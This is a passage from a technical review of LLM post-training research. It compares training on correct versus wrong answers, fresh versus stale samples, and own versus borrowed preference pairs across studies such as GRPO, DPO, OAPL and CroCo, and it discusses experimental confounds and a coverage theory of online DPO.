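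If removing wrong answers from training narrows the policy, it should hurt accuracy over many attempts more than accuracy on the first. Zhu and colleagues measured both after training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight newly sampled answers to each. One run used only the correct answers and another used only the wrong ones. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on a single attempt and in at least one of 256 attempts.

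| Training | MATH, 1 | MATH, 256 | AIME 2025, 1 | AIME 2025, 256 | AMC23, 1 | AMC23, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| **Correct answers only** | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| **Wrong answers only** | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| **GRPO** | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| **PPO** | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

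When the model had one attempt per problem, training on only the correct answers and training on only the wrong answers worked about equally well. Correct answers were slightly better on two benchmarks and wrong answers on the third, roughly as the identity predicts. The model could improve by 12 points on MATH without training on a correct answer because making wrong answers less likely makes other answers more likely, and this model already had good alternatives.

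At 256 attempts, the model trained only on correct answers scored below the untrained one on all three benchmarks. The AIME figures are noisy, since 10 points there is three problems out of 30. MATH is better evidence, and on it this model was already behind the untrained one at eight attempts.

Zhu and colleagues also tracked entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy fell quickly when the model was trained only on correct answers, stayed close to its original level when it was trained only on wrong answers, and fell more gradually with GRPO and PPO. Their explanation is that an update that raises the probability of a token from a correct answer lowers the probability of every alternative, including good ones, while an update that lowers the probability of a token from a wrong answer raises the probability of the alternatives.

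That is accurate for one sample, but on fresh samples the two kinds of update have the same average, because the good alternatives are also sampled and their probabilities raised. The narrowing must come from something the average leaves out, such as the chance drift described above. This fits their observation that training on wrong answers stops by itself once the policy no longer makes mistakes on a problem, whereas training on correct answers continues to change the policy. Their runs also depart from strictly on-policy training, because they take several steps on each batch and clip the probability ratios.

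Positive-only training did worse on a second model, Qwen3-4B with its reasoning mode switched off, which it failed to improve at all. Training only on wrong answers reached 94.0% first-attempt accuracy on MATH, about the same as GRPO's 93.9% and close to the original model's score with reasoning mode on. The identity's prediction therefore fails on this model even at one attempt.

When a model trains on wrong answers alone, its performance declines after hundreds of updates. Zhu and colleagues avoided this by including correct answers at a tenth of their usual weight. Their model matched the best first-attempt accuracy on MATH, at 76.6%, and still solved 96.7% of the problems within 256 attempts. Given the identity, the weights probably matter mainly through noise and the small departures from on-policy training.

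Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found a smaller role for negative samples. Their positive-only method, RAFT++, samples four answers to each of 1,024 problems, keeps the correct ones and trains on them with PPO-style ratios and clipping. They measured the average accuracy over 16 samples on three benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct |
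|---|---|---|
| **None** | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| **RAFT++, correct answers only** | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| **REINFORCE, rewards of 1 and −1** | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| **PPO** | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| **GRPO** | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 rounds. Then its entropy levelled off at a low value, its progress slowed and GRPO overtook it. The final gap was under a point for both models. An average over 16 samples estimates first-attempt accuracy, so these figures can't show whether RAFT++ also lost accuracy when allowed many attempts, as Zhu and colleagues' positive-only model did. The falling entropy suggests that it may have.

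Xiong and colleagues also kept entropy up without negative samples by relaxing the upper clipping limit, so that an unlikely token from a correct answer could gain more probability before clipping stopped it. This stabilised the Llama model's entropy and improved RAFT++ late in training, so negative samples are not the only way to preserve diversity.

Some negative samples did harm. When REINFORCE gave wrong answers a reward of −1, dropping the problems on which all four answers were wrong helped most. The policy almost never solves such problems, so the expected update is close to zero, and lowering the probability of four particular wrong answers mostly adds noise. Training on wrong answers alone gives these problems full weight, which may also be why Zhu and colleagues' runs eventually deteriorated.

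Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE comes mainly from ignoring problems where every answer is wrong. But subtracting each problem's average reward also gives those problems zero weight, and when they tried it, the reward didn't improve and the policy drifted further.

### Successes from an older policy

The runs described so far used fresh or nearly fresh samples, but Zhao and colleagues also tested their positive-only recipe on older ones. They sampled answers to as many questions as 50 ordinary steps would use, filtered them, trained on the result for one pass and repeated this seven times. The questions, loss and filter were the same as in the fresh-sample run. On MATH-500, the 7B model's answers became only a little shorter and its accuracy dropped substantially.

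The size of the effect is surprising, because a model that fitted the first collection perfectly would have given only correct answers under 3,500 tokens. Positive-only losses also worked with older samples in two earlier experiments. Tang and colleagues' Best-of-2 did about as well on shuffled data as on fresh data, and Chen and colleagues' Iterative-SFT worked when new samples were drawn only once per epoch. Zhao and colleagues show the comparison for one model on one benchmark, so it isn't clear which difference between the studies explains the conflicting results.

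Their tests of sampling temperature suggest how mismatched successes can do damage. When they sampled at a temperature of 0.3 or 0.6 instead of 1, the answers became much too short and performance fell or collapsed. Low-temperature samples come from a sharper distribution than the policy's own. A positive-only loss pulls the policy towards that distribution, so each round makes the policy even sharper.

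### Failures from an older policy

Saved failures are more dangerous to train on than saved successes. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, by Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, explains why using rewards of 1 and −1. A saved success contributes $\log\pi_\theta(y)$ to the objective, which can't rise above zero, whereas a saved failure contributes $-\log\pi_\theta(y)$, which grows without limit as the response's probability approaches zero. The optimiser can therefore keep raising the objective by lowering the probability of a single failure that the policy would never produce again, and the model's parameters deteriorate in the process. With fresh samples, the push to lower a failure's probability weakens as the failure becomes rare.

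The method in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* treats the two kinds of sample differently. If the policy that generated the data gave a response the probability $\mu(y)$, the weights are

$$w(y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{for a success},\\[2pt] \min\!\big(\pi_\theta(y)/\mu(y),\,1\big) & \text{for a failure}.\end{cases}$$

Suppose a wrong answer had a probability of 1% when the model wrote it, and that probability has since fallen to 0.01%. Fresh sampling would now produce the answer a hundredth as often, so this method gives it a weight of 0.01, while plain REINFORCE on saved data still gives it full weight. For wrong answers that have become less likely, the expected gradient is exactly what fresh samples would give.

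Applying the same ratio to successes would slow learning. A correct answer to which the policy currently assigns low probability would get a tiny weight, even though the policy has the most to learn from it. So successes keep the full weight they would have in supervised training.

The paper tested this on grade-school mathematics with Llama 3 8B. As the policy moved away from the old policy that had generated the data, plain REINFORCE got much worse and PPO stopped improving. DPO did better, and the new method did best. Dropping the failures would also have been stable, but it would have discarded much of the generated data and kept the policy closer to the old one.

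Arnal and colleagues' lowered baseline is a simpler way to reduce the influence of old failed samples. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) shows that lowering the baseline is the same as adding a term that imitates an older version of the policy. In an off-policy test on seven mathematics benchmarks in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), the lowered baseline averaged 48.4% and GRPO 46.4%, but it scored below GRPO on the three sets of competition problems, AMC23, AIME24 and AIME25.

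Failures can also get too much weight because they are long. Hu and colleagues continued one of their tool-use runs with a loss that averages over all tokens in the batch, which gives long responses more influence. When the failures are long, the total weight pushing their likelihood down exceeds the total weight pushing the successes up. Over about 150 updates, the average response grew from 2,573 to 3,947 tokens, and the share that hit the length limit rose from 19% to 45%. *ASymPO* (2026) describes a related imbalance in asynchronous training, where successes and failures have different likelihoods under the current policy and so no longer offset each other in the loss.

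When a method controls these problems, training on slightly stale samples lowers performance only a little. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in two ways, using the same number of responses and updates. The first updated the model on each batch of 128 responses as it arrived. The second collected 512 responses and split them into four updates, so the last three updates used samples that were one to three updates old. Average accuracy was 28.5% with fresh samples and 26.8% when some were stale.

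Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, went much further and still beat GRPO. Their method, OAPL, replaces the policy gradient with a regression. For a response from the older policy $\mu$, the loss is

$$\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\mu(y)}-\big(r(y)-\hat V\big)\Big)^2,\qquad \hat V=\beta\log\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}e^{r(y_i)/\beta},$$

where $G$ is the number of answers to the same prompt. If two of eight answers are correct and $\beta=1$, the loss is smallest when each correct answer is 1.90 times as likely as under the old policy and each wrong one 0.70 times as likely. A wrong answer that falls below its target gets pushed back up. This is the same kind of brake as IPO's target margin, and it removes the unlimited reward for suppressing old failures. In their mathematics runs, the brake was much looser than in this example, because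 they used a separate and far smaller $\beta$ in the regression term.

In the OAPL experiment, Qwen3-4B-Thinking was trained on mathematics, and the policy generating the samples received new weights only every 50 updates. The GRPO baseline used samples at most one update old and corrected for the lag with importance ratios. OAPL had higher accuracy on all three competition benchmarks at one, five and ten attempts, averaged over three runs. It also remained stable when the interval was 100 updates. GRPO's entropy collapsed and OAPL's did not, although both methods lower the probability of wrong answers. Negative samples therefore don't keep a policy diverse by themselves.

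On programming problems, Ritter and colleagues let the lag grow to about 400 updates. Their 14-billion-parameter model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, which other researchers had trained from the same starting point with a version of GRPO. OAPL used about 200,000 generated answers and DeepCoder about 650,000. Reinforcement learning with negative samples can therefore work well without fresh data. But OAPL and GRPO differ in their losses as well as their sampling schedules, and only a run of OAPL on fresh samples would show how much accuracy, if any, it lost by training on stale ones.

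## Preference-pair studies that change who wrote the responses

Most preference tasks have no checker, only pairs of responses and a judge. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 keep the paired format but change who wrote the responses. In most of these studies, "on-policy" means that the model being trained wrote its responses once, before training or before each round. They therefore provide more evidence about whose responses to use than about how recently the model must have generated them.

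### Own and borrowed responses under two losses

*CroCo* comes closest to a crossed design. In its main runs, EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, generates 64 responses to each prompt, and an external reward model scores them. For DPO, the winner is the top-scoring response and the loser is the one whose score is closest to two standard deviations below the prompt's average. A supervised run trains on the top-scoring response alone. *CroCo* then repeats both runs with responses from aya-3B, a smaller model, so it covers all four combinations of training method and response source.

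There are seven languages, and the model trains either on one language at a time or on all of them together, which makes 14 settings. DPO on the model's own responses beat the starting model in 10 of the 14. With aya-3B's responses it did so in 8, and its largest gain was 1.7 points. Averaging the published results over the 14 settings gives these changes in benchmark score, in points:

| Loss | EuroLLM's own responses | aya-3B's responses |
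|---|---|---|
| **DPO** | +0.6 | +0.1 |
| **Supervised, best response only** | −0.4 | −5.7 |

The paper concludes that the gains require on-policy data, but for DPO the difference is only 0.4 points, and in Danish the off-policy responses did better (a gain of 1.7, against 1.0 and 1.1). The source of the responses mattered far more for the positive-only loss, which lost 5.3 points when they were off-policy. On-policy sampling and negative gradients look like partial substitutes, as they did on Tajwar and colleagues' bandit.

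I would not lean hard on the size of that interaction.

The supervised runs used 40 times DPO's learning rate, so they probably changed the model much more, and a model that hardly changes in training can't be hurt much by its data. aya-3B is also the weaker model, so imitating it should lower EuroLLM's scores whether or not on-policy data helps. *CroCo* attributes the gap to who wrote the responses and not to their quality, but showing that would require responses from another model at least as good as EuroLLM.

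Training aya-3B on its own best responses with the supervised, positive-only loss still lowered its scores in all 14 settings, by 3.0 to 10.6 points. One possible reason is its low sampling temperature, which was 0.1, compared with 0.7 for EuroLLM. Zhao and colleagues' positive-only runs also got worse when trained on low-temperature samples.

DPO barely changed aya-3B's benchmark scores. The text reports 11 gains in 14 settings, but the table shows 7. On open-ended answers in the seven languages, however, one language model judge chose the DPO version over the original 55–66% of the time, and a second did so 47–55% of the time. The benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reading comprehension, so they may be a better measure of what a model has kept than of whether people would prefer its answers.

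### When other models' responses work better

A model's own responses can also be the worse training data. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, trained three models with DPO on prompts from UltraFeedback. One set of pairs used the dataset's responses, which various other models had written. For the other set, the current policy wrote two responses to each prompt. The same preference model, PairRM, labelled both sets, so differences in the results can't come from the labeller, as they might in Swamy and colleagues' main comparison.

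Each model went through two rounds, in every combination of the two sources, and wrote new responses before each on-policy round. The table shows how much each round changed the win rate against GPT-4's answers on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, after a correction for length:

| Round | Llama-3 8B, own | Llama-3 8B, dataset | Zephyr 7B, own | Zephyr 7B, dataset | Phi-2, own | Phi-2, dataset |
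|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | +9.5 | +3.1 | +5.6 | +12.7 | −1.6 | +0.2 |
| **Second, after the dataset** | +12.8 | +0.1 | +12.5 | +3.0 | −1.1 | +0.5 |
| **Second, after own responses** | +10.5 | +2.3 | +5.5 | +8.5 | +1.3 | +1.5 |

In the first round, on-policy pairs were about 3 times as effective as the dataset for Llama-3 but only 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr. After one round on the dataset, Zephyr behaved like Llama-3, gaining four times as much from its own responses as from the dataset. Zephyr reached 33.3% when it trained on the dataset first and its own responses second, but only 22.2% in the reverse order.

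Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, the policy rarely writes a good response, so comparing two of its own samples gives little information about the judge's preferences, and it needs more diverse pairs. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, the policy can already write good responses and gains more from high-quality pairs close to its own output.

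This need not conflict with Tajwar and colleagues' finding that fresh sampling helps most when the reward peaks far from the starting policy. The fixed data in their bandit experiment contained few good responses, whereas UltraFeedback includes responses from models stronger than Zephyr.

To separate diversity and quality from on-policy sampling, Sun and colleagues also trained Zephyr on pairs in which Llama-3 had written both responses. A GPT-4 judge preferred these responses to the dataset's winners 59% of the time. Even so, the Llama-3 pairs added 5.4 points in the first round, compared with 12.7 for the dataset. When Zephyr had already trained for a round on the dataset, the Llama-3 pairs added 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more of the dataset and 12.5 for Zephyr's own responses.

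The first-round result is good evidence that better responses don't always make better pairs. However, Sun and colleagues measure diversity by the difference in log-probability between the two responses in a pair, which captures contrast within pairs more than variety across the dataset. Tang and colleagues saw a similar failure when their best policy wrote both responses, perhaps because a contrastive loss largely cancels what the two responses share.

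In the second round, training on Zephyr's own responses gave a length-corrected win rate 4 points higher than training on Llama-3's, so on-policy data may have a benefit beyond response quality. But without the length correction, both runs won about 37% of comparisons.

To find which stage a policy is in, Sun and colleagues use a simple test:

1. The policy writes two responses to each of 2,000 held-out prompts.
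2. PairRM compares each of them with each of the dataset's two responses, making four comparisons per prompt.
3. If the policy wins fewer than half of all the comparisons, it is in the first stage and should train on the dataset. Otherwise it should train on its own responses.

The underlying theory posits an ideal distribution of text in which the log-probabilities of two responses determine how often the judge prefers one to the other. It then compares how close the policy and the dataset's authors come to that ideal. Sun and colleagues assume that the policy gives its own responses a higher probability than the dataset's, and that the dataset's authors do the reverse, so the comparison reduces to a win rate.

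Zephyr scored 0.40 at the start and 0.66 after a round on the dataset, while Llama-3 started at 0.62. Across these three models and two others, the test picked the better source in 14 of 15 cases. Many of these cases were easy or unimportant, because the three weakest models stayed below 10% on length-corrected AlpacaEval and the two sources often differed by less than two points. The test also measures quality but not diversity. On quality alone, Llama-3's pairs should have been better than the dataset for Zephyr's first round, but they were much worse.

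The pattern was weaker with SLiC-HF, another contrastive loss. In the first round, on-policy pairs were about 1.5 times as effective as the dataset for Llama-3 and 0.7 times as effective for Zephyr. Llama-3 fell from 28.9% to 12.7% when it trained on the dataset and then on its own responses, a sequence that had worked well with DPO. So the value of on-policy pairs depends on the loss as well as the model. But both losses push down the likelihood of the rejected response, and without a positive-only run, we can't tell from this study whether the source of the responses matters because of that term.

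### Better winners or worse losers

If pushing down bad responses is important, we might expect the choice of bad responses to matter. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* by changing one side of each preference pair at a time. They collected five responses to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO.

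On UltraFeedback prompts, with the worst response always as the loser, replacing a low-ranked winner with the best one raised the AlpacaEval score from 25.8% to 36.5%. With the best response always as the winner, replacing the second-best loser with the worst one raised it only from 33.6% to 36.5%. In another test, keeping the winners identical and widening the reward gap by choosing worse losers added 0.8 to 1.4 points.

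Pan and colleagues also derive the policy that minimises DPO's loss when winners and losers are drawn independently:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where $\pi_w(y)$ and $\pi_l(y)$ are the response's shares among winners and losers. With $\beta=0.1$, a response twice as common among winners as among losers has its reference probability multiplied by $2^{10}=1{,}024$, before normalisation. The formula treats the two sides symmetrically, since halving a response's share among losers has the same effect as doubling its share among winners. It therefore gives no general reason for winners to matter more. Pan and colleagues' argument is narrower: changing how often the losers include responses that winners rarely contain may make little difference, because the policy avoids those responses anyway.

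Another of their theorems concerns what they call online DPO, in which the winners stay fixed and the current policy writes only the losers. When $\beta$ is small, every pair has nearly the same weight, and the push-down term almost averages to zero by the identity behind SPIN's equivalence to supervised training. This leaves supervised training on the winners plus a small KL penalty. *CroCo* cites this result to explain why its online DPO run gained so little, but the policy wrote both responses in that run, so there were no fixed winners to imitate.

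The experiments agree with the theorem, and together they come close to a direct test of the push-down term. The four trained models below all learned from the same winners on UltraFeedback:

| Training | AlpacaEval | Knowledge (MMLU) | Instructions (IFEval) | TruthfulQA | Arithmetic (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| **Supervised, winners only** | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
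| **DPO, losers from the current policy** | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |
| **DPO, second-best response as loser** | 33.6 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 58.7 | 79.0 |
| **DPO, worst response as loser** | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |

On AlpacaEval, supervised training did about as well as DPO with the worst losers and better than DPO with the second-best ones. This is evidence against always needing a push-down term with fixed data. When the winners are far better than anything the model usually writes, imitating them may be enough, as it was on the small version of Tajwar and colleagues' bandit. On the other benchmarks, though, DPO with the worst losers beat supervised training by 1 to 5 points.

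The finding about rejected responses is weaker evidence against the push-down explanation than it seems. Every DPO run pushes some response down, so changing the quality of the rejected response tests which response to push down, not whether to push one down at all.

The source of the losing response also seems to matter more than its quality. Pan and colleagues trained on data in which 10% of the pairs had losers from the policy itself. With high-quality winners, this raised the AlpacaEval score from 34.5% to 39.4%, a larger gain than any change in the losers' quality produced. With low-quality winners, it added only about 2 points. Raising the share to 20% brought no further gain in either case. The benefit did not extend to TruthfulQA, where the score fell by about 2 points with high-quality winners.

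### Splitting an update into two parts

*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces *endpoint probing* to study what the push-down term did during training, which comparing finished models can't show. The method treats the final model's responses to held-out prompts as "endpoints" and examines earlier checkpoints to find which part of the update was moving the model towards them.

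Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}$ be the average negative log-likelihood of the endpoints. For any part $\mathcal{L}$ of the training loss, the score is

$$\delta(\mathcal{L})=\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}\cdot\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}.$$

A positive score means that a small step on that part of the loss would make the endpoints more likely. The scores of the positive and negative parts sum to the score of the whole loss because gradients add. For DPO, the positive part makes the winners more likely and the negative part makes the losers less likely, each with DPO's usual weights.

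Wang and colleagues studied DPO on fixed UltraFeedback pairs. On held-out prompts from the same dataset, the positive part accounted for most of the model's movement towards its endpoints. On prompts from a different dataset, the positive part at first moved the model towards the endpoints while the negative part moved it away, and later they swapped. Removing the negative part early or the positive part late lowered the win rate, even though each was moving the model away from the endpoints at the time.

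That last result is an important check because the endpoints are only where a run happened to finish, and a model can move towards them without improving.

In PPO and GRPO, the positive part moved the model towards the endpoints throughout and the negative part moved it away. Wang and colleagues suggest that the negative part sustains exploration. PPO and DPO differ in their losses and in how they weight responses, as well as in their use of fresh samples, so we can't conclude that fresh samples change the role of the negative part.

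The zero-mean identity gives another reason for doubt, because it implies that fresh sampling alone doesn't make the negative part of the update oppose the positive part. In the earlier three-response example with a baseline of 0.3, the correct answer contributed $(-0.126,\,0.147,\,-0.021)$ to the expected update on fresh samples, and the two wrong answers together contributed $(-0.054,\,0.063,\,-0.009)$. These vectors point in the same direction, so any endpoint probe would give them the same sign. In online DPO, the winner's and loser's parts also have identical expected gradients when the policy writes both responses and every pair has equal weight.

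The opposite signs in PPO may come from how the policy sampled. Wang and colleagues' PPO runs excluded the least likely tokens from sampling, which makes the samples more typical than those from the policy's full distribution. If the sampler in the example never returned C, it would return A two-thirds of the time and B one-third. Raising the probability of every response it returned would then change the logits by about $(0.07,\,0.03,\,-0.10)$ instead of zero. Positive updates would shift the policy towards responses that are already common, and negative updates would shift it away from them. This could produce opposite signs because the endpoints are the final model's own most likely responses. This explanation is a conjecture, and GRPO's division by response length could have a similar effect.

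### How often to refresh the pairs

Sun and colleagues' second round gives a rough idea of how much refreshing the responses helps. Llama-3 gained 9.5 points from training on its own responses and another 10.5 after writing new ones, whereas a second round on the dataset added almost nothing. Each round lasted nearly 480 updates, so by the end the model was training on pairs written that many updates earlier. The second round also reset the reference policy, so isolating the contribution of the new responses would require a second pass over the first round's responses.

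*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varies the refresh rate more directly. It compares offline DPO, online DPO and "semi-online" DPO, which updates the model that generates the responses only at intervals. On both mathematics and open-ended instructions, semi-online DPO performed about as well as fully online DPO, and both did much better than offline DPO.

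## Where the experiments differ and which confounds remain

The table lists the experiments that come closest to separating fresh sampling from the push-down term. The last row is new. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) ran DPO with and without fresh samples to test a theory of why fresh samples help.

| Study | Cells filled | Held fixed | Budget matched by | Outcome | Parameters |
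|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tajwar and colleagues | All four on the bandit and length tasks; on chat, each factor separately | Starting policy, minibatch size | Gradient steps; KL on the bandit | True or gold reward | 0.9M to 7B |
| Tang and colleagues | All four, plus shuffled data | Loss within each comparison, original pairs | KL from the starting policy | Win rate, gold model as judge | 770M, some up to 11B |
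| Noukhovitch and colleagues | Fresh to stale, with and without push-down | Number of updates | Gradient steps, also KL | Win rate, gold model as judge | 410M to 2.8B |
| Swamy and colleagues | Fresh and fixed, both with push-down | Loss, main hyperparameters, preference data | Gradient steps | Win rate, GPT-4o as judge | 1.4B and 2.8B |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | All four | Starting model, questions | Accuracy on the new task | Accuracy on older benchmarks | 3B |
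| Chen and colleagues | Fresh with and without push-down; fixed without | Loss and author, in one comparison | Epochs | Accuracy lost on other tasks | 1B to 8B |
| Hu and colleagues | Fresh, with and without push-down | Weight on each correct answer | Gradient steps | Mathematics accuracy | 7B |
| Arnal and colleagues | Stale, with push-down of varying strength | Everything but the baseline | Gradient steps | Mathematics accuracy | 8B |
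| *CroCo* | Own and borrowed responses, with and without push-down | Prompts, scoring model | Prompts | Benchmarks in seven languages | 9B |
| Sun and colleagues | Own and borrowed responses, both with push-down | Loss, labeller | Prompts per round | AlpacaEval | Up to 8B |
| Kim, Yun and colleagues | Fresh and fixed, both with push-down | Loss, labeller | Passes over the prompts | Win rate, reward | 1.4B and 8B |

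Four of these studies claim all four cells, but no two of them mean the same thing by a cell.

### Three meanings of "offline"

An offline dataset may contain another author's responses, the starting policy's own responses, or shuffled responses from later versions of the policy. The apparent effect of fresh sampling depends heavily on which dataset is the baseline.

Responses from another author differ from fresh policy samples in three ways. They don't match the policy even at the first update, they aren't replaced as the policy changes, and they may be better or worse than what the policy writes. This difference in quality can reverse the result, as it did when Zephyr learned more from UltraFeedback than from its own samples. Using responses from the starting policy removes the initial mismatch, so the main remaining difference is that the responses aren't replaced during training. With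 that baseline, Swamy and colleagues' six-point gap shrank to two points, although the labeller changed as well. Shuffling the responses from an online run keeps the data the same and changes only their order.

Kim, Yun and colleagues used the starting policy's own responses in their summarisation test. One Pythia model trained for five rounds, generating two new summaries of each post before each round. The other made five passes over the first round's summaries. Averaged over five runs, the online model improved substantially, while the offline model levelled off early and got worse after its first pass. This is a fairly clean test of refreshing the training data, but the online model also trained on five times as many summaries and labels. A third model, trained on five batches of summaries from the starting policy, would show how much of the gain came from quantity.

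Changing the source of the responses also changes which responses each one is compared with. Kim, Bai and colleagues' 2025 analysis of DPO shows that, ignoring spillovers from other responses, a gradient step raises a response's probability if that response wins more of its comparisons than the current policy implies. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response with reward 2 wins 88% of the time against responses with reward 0, but only 50% against responses with reward 2. At the start of training, DPO implies a 50% win rate for every pair. The same response therefore gets a strong initial push in a dataset where its competitors have reward 0 and none in a dataset where they have reward 2, even if it appears equally often in both.

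In Shenfeld and colleagues' contrastive run, GPT-4o wrote the winners and another model wrote the losers, so the policy could reduce its loss partly by learning to distinguish the two models' writing styles. Using wrong answers from GPT-4o as the losers would have removed that shortcut.

### What else changes with the loss

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* points out that DPO's loss doesn't depend on how the samples were generated, which makes DPO convenient for studying sampling. There is no comparably convenient way to study the push-down term, because replacing DPO with supervised training also changes much else.

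A better comparison would keep one loss and vary a coefficient $\lambda$ on the push-down term. For DPO, the update would be

$$w\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\lambda\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big],\qquad w=\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\,m_\theta),$$

with $w$ treated as a constant within each step. Setting $\lambda=1$ gives ordinary DPO. Setting $\lambda=0$ removes the push on the loser but still uses the loser and the reference policy to decide how much the pair should count.

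The experimenter would then have to equalise the size of the updates. On fresh pairs with equal weights, the expected update is $1+\lambda$ times the winner's part, so ordinary DPO ($\lambda=1$) takes steps twice as large as the version without push-down ($\lambda=0$), and dividing by $1+\lambda$ corrects this. On fixed data, no single factor corrects the difference, because $\lambda$ also changes the direction of the update. One could instead rescale every update to the same length, or tune the learning rate equally thoroughly for each value of $\lambda$. Even then, the two versions might drift from the reference policy at different rates, so both should have the same explicit KL penalty, estimated on the policy's own samples.

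Tajwar and colleagues' modified best-of-N and Arnal and colleagues' adjustable baseline come closest to this design, but no study in the table varied such a coefficient on both fresh and fixed preference data.

The information a loss uses can matter as much as its push-down term. In chat experiments, Kim, Yun and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with three losses, all of which push some responses down relative to others. DPO uses only which response won. Preference distillation uses the reward model's estimated probability that each response would win. REBEL fits the change in the two responses' relative log-probability to the difference between their rewards. On length-corrected AlpacaEval, fresh samples beat fixed ones by 4.2 points with DPO, 7.5 with preference distillation and about 9 with REBEL. Comparing DPO with REBEL would therefore show a large interaction between loss and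 sampling that the presence of a push-down term could not explain.

REBEL also differs in replacing its reference policy after each round, as many iterative versions of DPO do. This weakens the regulariser because the effect of the reward compounds, as it does over repeated rounds of online RWR. If every round reaches its optimum, three rounds with $\beta=0.1$ lead to the same policy as one run with $\beta\approx0.033$, so an offline run that keeps its original reference and $\beta=0.1$ isn't a matched control. Kim, Yun and colleagues kept the original reference in their online DPO runs for this reason. REBEL's score did fall after its third round, as they predicted, but by less than a point.

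### Equal budgets, different winners

Suppose two policies train with the same loss, one on a fixed set of 32,000 responses and the other on 64 new responses per update. These numbers are invented:

| Updates | Fixed data: KL | Fixed data: win rate | Fresh samples: KL | Fresh samples: win rate | Fresh responses used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 53% | 2 | 51% | 32,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 57% | 4 | 54% | 64,000 |
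| 2,000 | 20 | 61% | 8 | 59% | 128,000 |
| 4,000 | 40 | 58% | 20 | 64% | 256,000 |

Whether fixed data or fresh sampling leads depends on how the runs are matched, and each of the following comparisons is valid. Fixed data leads by two points after 2,000 updates, but fresh sampling leads by six after 4,000. At a KL divergence of 20, fresh sampling leads by three points. If each policy may use only 32,000 different responses, fixed data can reach 61% by reusing them, while the fresh-sampling run has to stop at 51%.

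Matching by gradient steps favours whichever method changes the policy faster, so a higher effective learning rate can look like a better method. Matching by KL divergence avoids this, but the divergence is itself a result of training. If fresh sampling helps partly by reducing drift, as Shenfeld and colleagues believe, then comparing policies at equal drift removes part of the benefit the experiment is meant to measure. KL estimates are also noisy, and Tang and colleagues based theirs on 256 prompts with one response to each.

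Counting responses makes sense when generating or labelling them uses the most resources. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) reports unusually detailed timings for training models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Each round took three to four hours to generate responses, about two hours to rate them and six to eight hours to train. A developer who already had a labelled dataset could have spent the first five or six hours on training, which would allow roughly 80% more updates. Comparisons at equal gradient steps don't give the offline method this extra training.

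### Coverage as a confound or as the mechanism

With fresh sampling, as the policy improves, the data contain more of the responses that an ideal policy would produce. Comparisons between those responses are more useful for finding the ideal policy. Kim, Yun and colleagues use this to build a theory of why online DPO learns faster.

They describe each response by a list of numerical features $\phi(x,y)$ and consider policies of the form

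$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)\big).$$

The ideal policy has parameters $\theta^*$. To measure how well a sampling policy $\pi$ covers it, they compare how much the features vary among the responses of each. If $V(\pi)$ is the covariance matrix of the features under $\pi$, the coverage constant is the smallest $C$ for which

$$V(\pi^*)\preceq C\,V(\pi),$$

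meaning that in every direction, the ideal policy's responses vary at most $C$ times as much as the sampled ones. A large $C$ is bad. It means that the sampler rarely shows some difference between responses that matters near the optimum, so the labels reveal little about it.

Let $C(r)$ be the worst value among policies within distance $r$ of the optimum. If round $k$ starts at distance $r_k$ and collects $n$ new pairs, DPO's guaranteed distance afterwards satisfies, up to logarithmic factors,

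$$r_{k+1}^2\approx\frac{c\,C(r_k)}{n},$$

where $c$ collects the constants. A smaller distance gives better coverage, which gives a smaller distance in the next round. For illustration, take $C(r)=e^{2r}$, $c/n=0.02$ and a starting distance of 2. Over five rounds the distance falls to 1.04, 0.40, 0.21, 0.17 and 0.17. If all five batches came from the starting policy, the constant would stay at $e^4\approx55$ and the same formula would give 0.47.

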